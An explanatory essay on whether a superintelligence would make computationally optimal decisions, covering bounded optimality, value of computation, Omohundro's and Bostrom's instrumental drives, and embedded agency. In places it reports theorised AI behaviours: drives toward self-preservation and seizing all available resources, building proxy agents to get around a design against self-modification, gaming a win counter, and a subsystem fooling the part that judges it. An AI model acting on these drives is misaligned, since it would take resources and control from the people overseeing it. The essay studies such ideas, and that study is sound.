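# Would a superintelligence reliably make computationally optimal decisions?

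## What computationally optimal decisions are

A computationally optimal decision is one made by using the available computing power as well as possible, taking into account the time and energy that computing uses. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive work. Some AI alignment researchers argue that a superintelligence would reliably make such decisions. In their view, it would stop thinking when further thought was not worth the time and energy, hand work to processes that use fewer resources when that is better, and miss no obvious gains. Others reply that any real agent has finite computing power, depends on parts it has to trust, and faces rivals who respond to it, and that greater capability does not remove these problems.

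A good deal of forecasting depends on the answer. If a superintelligence wastes nothing, people can predict part of its behaviour without knowing how it works, because they can expect it to follow any good plan they can see or a better one. People can't forecast companies this way. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, uses a nuclear plant as an example. If economic theory implied that corporations were this efficient, a buyer with a well-written contract could count on getting the best plant design that humans can imagine.

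"Optimal" covers three claims here that people often confuse: that the system decides well, that it uses computation well, and that its decisions all serve one consistent goal. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) distinguishes the first two. It defines the "object value" of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as its expected result when computing is treated as free, and the "comprehensive value" as that result minus the cost of the computing. Two chess programs that play identical moves, one on a phone and one on a room full of servers, have the same object value but very different comprehensive values. Consistency is separate from both. A man who saves for a house all week and then spends the savings on a party on Saturday may choose well and quickly both times, but his choices don't serve a single goal.

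### Expected utility and four standards of rationality

The usual yardstick for deciding well is expected utility: the value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and added up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* takes as its example a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chance. For someone who cares only about the money, the bet is worth €5. Raise the chance of losing to two-thirds and it is worth nothing. In general a prospect P with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on has the value

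V(P) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

where each p is a probability and u, the utility function, gives a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent's preferences fit this formula if they meet a few conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two prospects, without going round in circles. If it ranks P above Q and Q above R, some gamble between P and R must be exactly as good to it as Q. And if it prefers P to Q, mixing the same chance of some other prospect into both must not reverse the preference.

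The formula leaves out the work of finding the best action. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, described this problem in 1967. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the resources used in thinking, but suspected that trying to do so would lead to a paradox.

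Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) sets out four standards of rationality that differ in how they account for the computation needed to decide. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. It may lack information, but it needs no time to think. No chess program on a personal computer can play like this under tournament rules. One could write a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game, but it would lose on time before choosing a move. That program meets only the weaker standard of calculative rationality, which requires it to eventually return the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian remark that this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

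Metalevel rationality takes computation time into account. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of a series of computations and the action they lead to. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier called this "type II" rationality. It depends on metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. But metareasoning itself takes time, and choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem.

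Bounded optimality, the standard that Russell and Subramanian recommend, means running the program that does best on a given machine in a given environment, with the cost of computing counted. In their notation the best program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where E is the set of environments the agent may face and V is the average utility the program earns there. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess. (Whether anyone can find it is a different question.) The standard never demands the impossible, then, but it is no promise of brilliance either. A pocket calculator running the best chess program that fits on it is bounded-optimal and plays terribly. A system could also outthink every human alive and fall far short of what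 its own hardware allows.

### Why the standard applies to programs

Algorithms for making decisions should be compared across the whole range of inputs an agent might meet, not on a single input. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes an agent that sees a number and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and "pass" earns $1. If the agent could pick a different algorithm for each number, the best one for any prime would print "prime" and halt. No algorithm is faster or more accurate on that number, but the agent can't use this fact to choose an algorithm, because it doesn't know which numbers are prime. Across all the numbers it might meet, an agent that uses a quick, usually correct test and passes whenever the test runs long may well do better than one that uses a slow test that never errs.

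An agent running the quick test will sometimes skip a number that it could have settled with a few more seconds. That single choice looks poor, but the program may still be the best one available. The same is true of Russell and Subramanian's main example, a mail-sorting machine. It reads the address on each letter and jams if it has not finished with the letter before the next one arrives, so its program has to balance accuracy against speed over a long stream of mail.

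How fast the program should be depends on its environment, as their figures for three decision procedures show. One takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the deadline always falls at 8 seconds, the machine should run the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure meets it only 30% of the time and averages 0.21, while the 5-second procedure meets it half the time and averages 0.25.

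So "reliably optimal" can at most mean that a superintelligence runs a program that no other program would beat on average, on its hardware and in its world. It could still make individual decisions that someone could improve on afterwards.

### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon wanted the definition of rational behaviour to include some of the chooser's own properties. He proposed satisficing as a more modest ideal than maximising. A satisficer looks through the options until one meets a preset "aspiration level", then takes it. For example, a driver might take the first parking space within five minutes' walk of their destination.

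In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) added that people can satisfice either by finding the exact optimum for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither way is better in general. By that account, a lot of optimising is a form of satisficing. For instance, Russell and Subramanian's proofs are exact, but they cover a simple machine that runs fixed sequences of procedures.

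Russell and Subramanian object that satisficing describes how people and firms behave without telling a designer what to build. It doesn't specify where to set the aspiration level, and once someone calculates the best level, the satisficer looks like an optimiser with a stopping rule. Economists commonly treat bounded rationality this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whereas Simon cared about how a search runs and what makes it stop. The two standards can agree in practice, and one of Russell and Subramanian's constructions stops when its answer reaches an aspiration level.

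Bounded optimality and satisficing support different expectations about how well an agent will perform. On average, a bounded-optimal agent does as well as any program could on the same machine. A satisficer may pass up a better option simply because it already has one that is good enough. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, thinks satisficing fits today's AI agents well, since they generally cannot compute the best course over all possible futures and have to settle for one that looks adequate.

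### The value of a computation

An agent that counts the cost of thinking needs some way to price each piece of it. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the method to 1968, when James Matheson applied a theory of what information is worth to computation, and Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search in the same way. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from one more computation, minus its cost:

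value of computation = expected value of the best action after the computation − expected value of the best action now − cost of the computation

When no computation has a positive value, in the rule that *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives, the agent stops thinking and acts.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A yields 10 for certain, while action B is equally likely to yield 20 or 4, an average of 12. If the agent acts immediately, it picks B. If it first runs a computation that reveals what B yields, it can take B when B yields 20 and A when B yields 4, which raises the average to 15. The computation is therefore worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 3.

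The agent might also offload the work, which means handing part of its thinking to a tool, a stored result, a copy, another agent or a successor. Suppose using a tool subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff, and the tool reports B's payoff correctly 95% of the time. After a report of 20, B is worth 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 4 = 19.2, so the agent takes it. After a report of 4, B is worth only 4.8, so the agent takes A, which is worth 10. The two cases average 14.6. This is slightly less than the 15 the agent could reach by itself, but using the tool subtracts less than doing the calculation would. The net gain is 1.6, so the agent should offload. If the tool is right only 75% of the time, the two cases give 16 and 10, which average 13. Subtracting 1 for the tool leaves 12, so there is no net gain.

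| Course of action | Expected payoff | Cost | Net result | Gain over acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take B at once | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Compute B's payoff | 15 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Use a tool that is right 95% of the time | 14.6 | 1 | 13.6 | 1.6 |
| Use a tool that is right 75% of the time | 13 | 1 | 12 | 0 |

The tool beats the agent's own computation only if it is right more than 87.5% of the time. At 62.5% or below, it is worth nothing even if it is free, because B looks at least as good as A after either report and the agent can take B regardless. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that a computation never has negative value before subtracting its cost, since the agent can always ignore the result. How much an agent learns from a computation is a poor guide to this value. Tuisov constructs problems in which the most informative computation has an arbitrarily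 small fraction of the value of the best one.

These sums assume that the agent acts straight after one computation. Hay and colleagues point out that a rule built on this assumption tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change an agent's mind. The 75% tool shows how. After it reports 4, the agent expects 10 from A, but its own computation would raise that to 12.5 for a cost of 2. Consulting the tool and then checking only the low reports nets 12.25 overall, a gain of 0.25 where the one-step sum showed zero. (Computing from the start still does better, at 13.)

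An agent may not know how reliable its tool is. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) treats an algorithm's reliability as another fact that can be worth the effort to learn. If the tool is equally likely to be right 95% or 55% of the time, it performs on average like the 75% tool, so the agent does better by computing for itself, which gains 1. Learning which tool it has before choosing would raise the expected gain to 1.3, so a test of the tool is worth up to 0.3.

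The method needs payoffs and computing costs on a single scale, and it assumes that thinking changes only the agent's beliefs and remaining resources. The second assumption is harder to maintain when an agent offloads thinking to a tool. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computer screens, notes that a tool may return information and also carry out actions on the screen, so consulting such a tool involves acting as well as thinking.

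### Waste and whose goals define it

Waste is spending a resource when an available alternative would serve the agent's own goals better. The alternative must be available to the agent when it decides, not just identifiable in hindsight. Suppose option A is worth 10, and the agent spends 2 on computation to learn the value of option B. If B is worth 4, the agent takes A and ends with 8 instead of the 10 it would have had by taking A immediately; if B is worth 20, it takes B and ends with 18 instead of 20. In hindsight, the computation looks like a waste of 2 in both cases, but the agent had no way to choose correctly without spending anything.

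Long deliberation misleads in a similar way. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations an optimal agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the example, perfect information is worth 3, so if each computation costs 0.1, the average can be no higher than 30. In a particular case, the agent may go well past the average. If its early results cancel out, it is back where it began, and another computation is again worth doing, however many it has already done.

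What counts as optimal also depends on the agent's goals. An agent for which any result under 10 means ruin will take A at once and refuse even the 95% tool, since using it could leave the agent with 9. An onlooker who considers only expected payoff would count that choice as a loss of 3.6. Another agent might want proof that its answer is right. Tuisov's account includes searches that may stop only when their answer is proven to be the best one. Such a search may continue long after finding the right answer, and the extra computation is wasted for someone who wants only the answer.

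People who predict that a superintelligence will waste no computation need to know its goals before they can infer much about what it will do. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem because they place the utility function outside the agent, as the designer's measure of performance. A mail sorter can be bounded-optimal by the post office's measure without having any goals. The prediction about superintelligence concerns the system's own goals, so it depends on the system having one consistent goal as well as using its computation well.

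## The case that capable agents become efficient

The main arguments that capable agents become efficient come from computer scientist Steve Omohundro, AI alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and philosopher Nick Bostrom. All three start from the idea that wasting resources leaves an agent with less of what it wants, whatever that is. An agent that can notice the waste and change how it works therefore has a reason to become more efficient.

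### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, considers AI systems that understand their own behaviour and can change themselves. He argues that such systems can be forecast, even though someone who understands today's version may not understand tomorrow's. He thinks self-improvement would push very different designs towards behaving like the perfectly rational agent in economics textbooks.

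Everything an agent does, including thinking, takes some amount of space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work). Having more of these resources would help with almost any goal, and so would using them more efficiently. An agent can use them more efficiently by choosing better actions or by changing the software and hardware that do the choosing. Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk* that a system that improves its algorithms or its rate of learning will perform better from then on. The system uses resources once to find and install the improvement, and benefits for as long as it runs.

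Omohundro calls anything that wastes an agent's resources, by the agent's own standards, a vulnerability. His example is a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Evolution would remove this habit from birds that lived among shiny bumpers, but it corrects only the mistakes that animals get the chance to make. A self-improving system could search for its weaknesses in advance, including those that nothing has yet exposed, so Omohundro expects the economists' model of a rational agent to describe AI systems better than it describes people. As Bales puts it in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the argument predicts that highly capable AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

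However, searching for every weakness could take a lot of resources. Omohundro allows for this, saying that a system will want to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". So his argument implies that a self-improving system will keep any flaw that would take more resources to remove than it wastes.

Omohundro (2008) derives four "drives" from this reasoning: to use resources efficiently, to preserve oneself, to acquire more resources and to find new ways of achieving one's goals. He describes drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. An agent with a goal that conflicts with a drive can ignore the drive, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that people don't have a drive to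 fill out their tax returns, although most have good reasons to do it.

### Dividing resources between parts

The efficiency drive leads to what Omohundro calls the Resource Balance Principle. His example is the design of a human body with limited room for a heart and lungs. Either organ works better if it is bigger. If a little extra space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should move space from the lungs to the heart until a little more would do equal good in either.

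The same reasoning applies to computing power. Suppose an agent has 10 units to divide between a planner and a memory. With *a* units, the planner adds 20a − a² to the agent's payoff on each task, and with *b* units, the memory adds 12b − b². Each extra unit given to either part helps less than the one before.

| Units for the planner | Units for the memory | Payoff from the planner | Payoff from the memory | Total |
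|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 35 | 110 |
| 6 | 4 | 84 | 32 | 116 |
| 7 | 3 | 91 | 27 | 118 |
| 8 | 2 | 96 | 20 | 116 |

When the planner has a units of computing power and the memory has b units, the planner's payoff rises at a rate of 20 − 2a per added unit and the memory's at a rate of 12 − 2b. If each has 5 units, these rates are 10 and 2, so the agent should move power from the memory to the planner. When the planner has 7 units and the memory has 3, both rates are 6, and moving more power would not raise the total payoff.

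The same principle applies to offloading, because an agent can also allocate resources outside itself. Suppose an outside service returns work worth 8 for every unit of computing power the agent hands over. The agent should hand over 2 units, leaving 6 for the planner and 2 for the memory. The planner and memory then yield 84 + 20 = 104 and the service yields 16, for a total of 120. Handing over a third unit would lower the total, because the agent's own modules would lose more than 8.

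The same reasoning also leads to thrift. If there were no such service but another user would pay 10 for each unit, the agent should keep 5 units for the planner and 1 for the memory and sell the other 4, for a total of 75 + 11 + 40 = 126. It would think less than its hardware allows because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

The principle requires each extra unit of resources to bring a smaller gain than the last. If the two modules returned a² and b² instead, an even split would equalise their rates of gain but give a total of 50, the lowest possible. Giving all 10 units to one module would yield 100.

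In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) expects a self-improving system to rebalance itself early on. He extends the idea of efficiency to the system's choice of memories, theorems and language. A memory is useful only if it helps with later decisions. A system that has met a tiger should store what it learned in full, since the information could save it from destruction, but it could compress or delete less important memories. Omohundro also expects such systems to find improvements too complicated for human programmers to bother with, such as keeping data compressed in a computer's main memory and unpacking it in the small, fast memory next to the processor.

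He also describes how the best design for an agent changes as computing power grows. He imagines a perfectly rational designer building the best agent possible with a given amount of computing power, similar to how bounded optimality is defined by the best program for a given machine. With almost no computing power, the best agent does the same thing every time. That is enough in a corridor with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right, where the agent only has to keep moving left. With slightly more power, the agent can look up a response to whatever it senses. With still more, it can learn, for instance by trying two levers with unknown rewards until it is fairly sure which is better.

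Agents at the next stage build models of the world and reason about them, which helps when there are too many possible situations to store a response for each. With still more power, it becomes worthwhile for an agent to reason about its own reasoning, and eventually to model and redesign every part of itself. Full rationality is the last stage, and agents can achieve it only in tiny worlds. If an agent has two possible sensations and two possible actions at each of 50 moments, calculating the best action directly takes on the order of 6 × 10³¹ steps.

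The best design never does worse with more computing power, since it can leave the excess unused, but each addition usually helps less than the last. So in a simple enough niche, a small-brained insect can be a better use of resources than a large-brained mammal. Likewise, an efficient superintelligence would probably contain many simple parts, because it would have no reason to deliberate about something a lookup table could handle.

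### Two routes to a highly optimised agent

Omohundro's argument concerns systems that improve themselves. Yudkowsky and Bagiński, in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, argue that a powerful agent is likely to be efficient even before it improves itself. By "relevant" they mean powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives. They think the practical ways of producing such an agent tend to put it under strong, general optimisation pressure. Training, for example, repeatedly adjusts an AI model to perform better across many kinds of task. If that pressure is too weak to make the agent efficient, they expect the agent to optimise itself once it is powerful enough.

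Developers who wanted a powerful agent without this kind of optimisation would therefore have to block both routes. In Yudkowsky and Bagiński's example, the developers would run known algorithms with a huge amount of computing power and somehow prevent the system from modifying itself or creating other agents. The ban on creating agents matters because a system that can't change its own code could build a better system to think for it. Omohundro similarly argues that a system designed to feel revulsion at changing its source code might build proxy agents to run the modified computations, or add a layer of software on top of its code and edit that instead. Yudkowsky and Bagiński think it would be harder to stop an agent from optimising itself than to build one without strong optimisation pressure.

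A commenter on another copy of the same entry, Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, doubts that most agents powerful enough to matter will have gone through strong, general optimisation. Omohundro's remarks about evolution give this doubt some support. Training, like evolution, corrects mistakes only in the situations it covers or in ones similar enough for the lesson to carry over, so a model could finish training with wasteful habits that show up only in unfamiliar situations. It would have to find and remove these habits itself, so the case for thorough efficiency depends mostly on self-optimisation.

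### Why a muddled agent would change

An agent can have a reason to become more efficient even if it isn't yet rational. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which adapts an example of Omohundro's, describes someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, they pay $50 for a taxi to each city they prefer to the last, and end up back in Berkeley with $150 less. Even an agent with confused and changing desires could see that it had lost money for nothing and try to act differently.

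To stop going round in circles, the agent only needs to care about money, notice the loss and be able to change its behaviour. It doesn't have to know decision theory or want to be rational. Its programmers might also step in if they don't want their AI to spend money on circular taxi rides, and a training process that rewards results would tend to discourage such rides. All this gives the agent a reason to stop circling, but not necessarily to make the rest of its preferences consistent.

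An agent can discover wasteful thinking in the same way. It might find that it spends an hour checking a certain kind of answer and never changes the answer, or that it does long sums step by step when a calculator would give the same results at once. If it compares the time it spent with what it gained and sees a clear pattern, it has a reason to check less or to use the calculator. It could learn this from experience, without calculating the value of each computation in advance.

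The Arbital entry accepts that perfect consistency would take more computation than any real agent could do. Suppose that B is a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove theorem A. An agent that considers A by itself may think it fairly unlikely. If the agent is later asked about A and B together, it may see from B how to prove A, and give the pair a higher probability than it gave A. This breaks a rule of probability, because two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. To avoid every such error, the agent would have to work out all the relevant consequences of its beliefs beforehand.

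The entry therefore claims only that optimisation will tend to remove damaging behaviour when this is possible "at a reasonable computational cost". An inconsistency that never harms the agent may not be worth fixing, even if the fix takes very little computation. A harmful one could survive if neither the process that built the agent nor the agent's self-improvement detected it. Because there are so many possible designs for a mind, the entry says it is highly probable that the argument does not apply to at least some of them.

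### Bostrom's instrumental reasons

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion through his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the idea with a traveller who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. Even without knowing what the structure is for, the traveller can guess that someone built it to move things efficiently.

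Cognitive enhancement is one of the intermediate goals Bostrom describes. Better reasoning usually leads to better decisions, so an agent has an incentive to improve its reasoning. He thinks this incentive would be very strong for an agent that has goals with few limits and a chance to become the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape the whole future.

But he doesn't expect every agent to want every kind of intelligence. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, particularly if storing and processing that knowledge takes a lot of resources. His example of an agent that becomes more efficient by becoming less intelligent is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

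Bostrom also sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. A clever bookmaker could exploit an agent with inconsistent beliefs by offering it a set of bets that is certain to lose. But an agent that never bets, or never expects to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent, and it saves the effort of checking them against each other. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to fix weaknesses that nobody is exploiting yet. The two views are compatible if the agent weighs the effort of each repair against the chance that someone will exploit the flaw, but such an agent would probably fall short of textbook rationality.

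Technological perfection, another of these goals, means finding more efficient ways to turn resources into whatever the agent values. A software agent, for example, might find an algorithm that lets it think faster on the same hardware. Bostrom also considers the effort of learning to use a new technology and fitting it in with existing ones. An agent may therefore be right to keep an older method even when a better one exists.

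Resource acquisition follows for similar reasons. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published by Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, adds that agents will prefer to get resources early because they can then use them for longer. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares have studied resource acquisition with a formal model, described in the Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The agent in their model takes a series of actions that use up resources and may produce new ones. They argue that, under very general assumptions, intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources.

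An agent with plenty of resources may look wasteful to people while being efficient by its own standards. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use its spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check makes success very slightly more certain, so checking is worthwhile as long as the agent has no better use for the resources.

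### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to agents that want something to happen in the world and act over time to bring it about. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* mentions "advanced nonagents", hypothetical, very powerful programs that don't work by modelling the consequences of possible actions, choosing one and observing the results. Such a program would have no goal that greater efficiency could serve. An agent's goal might also concern its own activity. For example, someone who spends $150 on a taxi ride in a circle hasn't necessarily wasted the money if they enjoy taxi rides.

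How the designer defines the goal matters too. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal counter that records its wins. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can raise the number without playing chess. This would achieve the robot's goal very efficiently, but it isn't what the designer wanted.

Self-optimisation also requires an agent that is able and willing to modify itself. Omohundro calls self-modification sensitive because a change that subtly alters the agent's goals could make it act against its present goals from then on. He therefore expects a system to study itself in detail and clarify its goals before changing anything.

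The agent with the planner and the memory would raise its payoff from 110 to 118 per task by moving from the even split to the best one. If the change might also permanently corrupt its goals, leaving a successor that is worth nothing to it, the agent should refuse when the chance of corruption is above about 6.8%. If the corrupted successor would work against it, giving it a payoff of −110 per task, the limit falls to about 3.5%.

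Many people fear that AI systems more capable than humans could be dangerous to humans. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself would have similar reasons to fear a more capable system, even one that resulted from its own self-improvement. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than people generally assume. His argument is strongest for large changes that create a much more capable successor. An agent with this fear could still stop checking answers that never change, or move a few units of computing power from its memory to its planner, since neither step creates a rival.

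Finally, an improvement is worth making only if it adds more payoff than the agent gives up to find and make it. If the agent with the planner and the memory has to give up 400 in payoff to find its best split, the gain of 8 per task makes up for this only after 50 tasks. An agent with fewer tasks ahead of it should keep the even split. An agent that has already reached 6 and 4 would gain only 2 more per task from the best split, so with 100 tasks left it should give up no more than 200 to find that split.

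## The case that real agents keep problems capability does not remove

Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom treat an agent's flaws as fixable by the agent itself whenever fixing them is worth the resources. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a different kind of problem, which arises because an agent is part of the world it is trying to change. An agent with more computing power is still part of that world, so some of these problems may remain however capable it becomes.

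"Embedded Agency" uses two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its world and one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that she is part of the world she reasons about and wants to change, smaller than that world and made of the same material. She can't hold a complete model of the world because she is smaller than it. Being made of the same material as everything around her, she can improve herself, but other things can also damage, copy or predict her.

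The best-known theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight, and it drops any program that conflicts with its observations. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, which Demski and Garrabrant accept because theorists often learn from models that nobody could run. But they object that AIXI has to be far bigger than the world it learns about, so it doesn't face the problems that come from being inside that world.

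An embedded agent has to choose actions even though its choice is a fact about the world. It also has to model a world larger than itself, trust the successors it builds, and keep its own parts working towards its goals.

### Taking 5 dollars instead of 10

An agent that chooses by comparing what each action would lead to can have a problem if it knows its own program. It may be able to work out which action it will take, and then the other actions are impossible as far as it can tell. It can't use ordinary probability to evaluate them, because the probability of a result given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

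The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent that reasons by proof can go wrong. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program, and it knows that it will receive the value of whichever bill it takes. The program searches for a long time for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

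One would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10. But let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent can reason about P as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Then the agent will find it and, since 5 is more than 0, take the 5.
2. The world will pay 5, so the first half of P will be true.
3. The agent will not take the 10. In logic, an "if … then" statement whose first part is false counts as true, whatever its second part says. So the second half of P will be true as well.
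4. A proof of P would therefore make P true.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "a proof of P would make P true", it can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the 5. Its belief about the 10 is true only because it never takes the 10, and thinking for longer would not correct the mistake.

No agent can be sure its hardware will work, and adding this uncertainty makes its probabilities well defined but does not fully solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it goes right only when it is malfunctioning. If this is why it always goes left, it is still choosing for a bad reason.

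The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. That would work for the two bills, but it can mislead an agent when the result depends on what others expect. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft but would never hire a habitual thief. Random trials would teach the agent that stealing pays, and it would lose the job if it acted on that lesson.

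### Modelling a world larger than oneself

A Bayesian agent, the standard ideal of a learner, starts with a set of weighted hypotheses and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Suppose it gives some hypothesis a starting weight of 1/1,000. Then the probability it assigns to any run of observations is at least 1/1,000 of the probability this hypothesis assigns, so it can't predict much worse than the hypothesis for long.

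The proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true world is among its hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world can't model that world in every detail, because its model would have to include an equally detailed model of itself. Without the assumption, the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may misjudge what causes what.

An agent's model can also change what it models. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, where the builders will look at the map and build the road differently, so no map can be accurate. Two players of rock-paper-scissors have a similar problem if each tries to predict the other by simulating them, because the first player's simulation includes the second player simulating the first, and so on without end.

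Theorists have made progress on this. Reflective oracles, a mathematical device from 2015, answer agents' questions about one another's behaviour, and answer at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses them to define embedded agents whose initial beliefs give some probability to the truth about each other, so their predictions of one another can be consistent.

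Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine a more direct repair, in which AIXI predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. They consider a world where the agent receives a reward of 1 when it plays 1 and 0 when it plays 0, and prove that for some sequences of actions, the modified agent never reliably learns this rule. A standard adjustment to its probabilities, however, lets it learn any world without randomness. The proof also lets an adversary choose the actions. The agent might never choose such a sequence itself, and nobody has shown that it would behave badly when making its own choices.

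Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle. They say its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how it would improve itself. This limitation matters here because such an agent never has to decide what is worth thinking about.

### Not knowing what follows from one's beliefs

Alexei is unsure only about which game he is playing. Once he knows the rules, he knows everything that follows from them. A finite agent also has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what it already believes. For example, the rules of chess determine the result of perfect play, but people who know all the rules still don't know what that result is.

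This problem affects ordinary learning as well as mathematics. To test a theory against an observation, an agent has to know how likely the observation would be if the theory were true. A theory might specify the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, yet the agent might be unable to work out whether it implies rain tomorrow. The agent then can't tell how far tomorrow's weather should raise or lower its confidence in the theory.

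Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits how well an agent can extend probability to logical statements, for example by giving an unproven theorem a probability of 70% and changing it as proofs come in. Gödel's theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory, so every computable starting point is wrong somewhere. Demski and Garrabrant say that if an agent starts from one and updates on each new proof, its beliefs may swing wildly and never settle on reasonable estimates.

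Logical uncertainty also means that no finite agent can protect itself against every clever bookmaker. Someone who knows the factors of a 300-digit number can win money from an agent that doesn't, even if the agent reasons well. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a weaker standard, which roughly requires an agent to avoid only the losing bets that a fairly quick computation could find.

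This is a sensible standard for a finite agent, but it lacks the ideal theory's clear target. An agent that knows how likely each outcome is can use expected utility to choose what to do. For a finite agent, much of the work is deciding which consequences to work out and how far to trust a guess about the rest. A superintelligence could work out far more consequences than a person could, but never all of them.

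### Successors and parts

An agent that improves itself or builds a more capable helper has to trust a successor it can't fully predict. If it could predict the successor's every move, it would have little need for it. People do this on a small scale when they plan a driving route to a new city but leave the steering to their future selves. Demski and Garrabrant compare the larger problem to royal succession, where a ruler chooses an heir who will later hold all the power. An agent that wants to prove its successor trustworthy also faces formal obstacles from logic.

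A successor that sincerely tries to serve the agent that built it may also have trouble working out what that agent wants. They compare it to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may want things that make no sense to the adult, and the adult could make it seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions.

The same difficulty appears inside a single agent. An agent that builds houses might give the stairs to a subsystem. If the subsystem optimizes only for stairs, it may propose plans that produce excellent stairs and a bad house. If it optimizes for the whole house, the agent now contains a second house-builder and hasn't simplified the problem. Another design has one part that forms beliefs and another that uses them to judge how well the agent is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, fooling the first may be easier for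 it than doing well.

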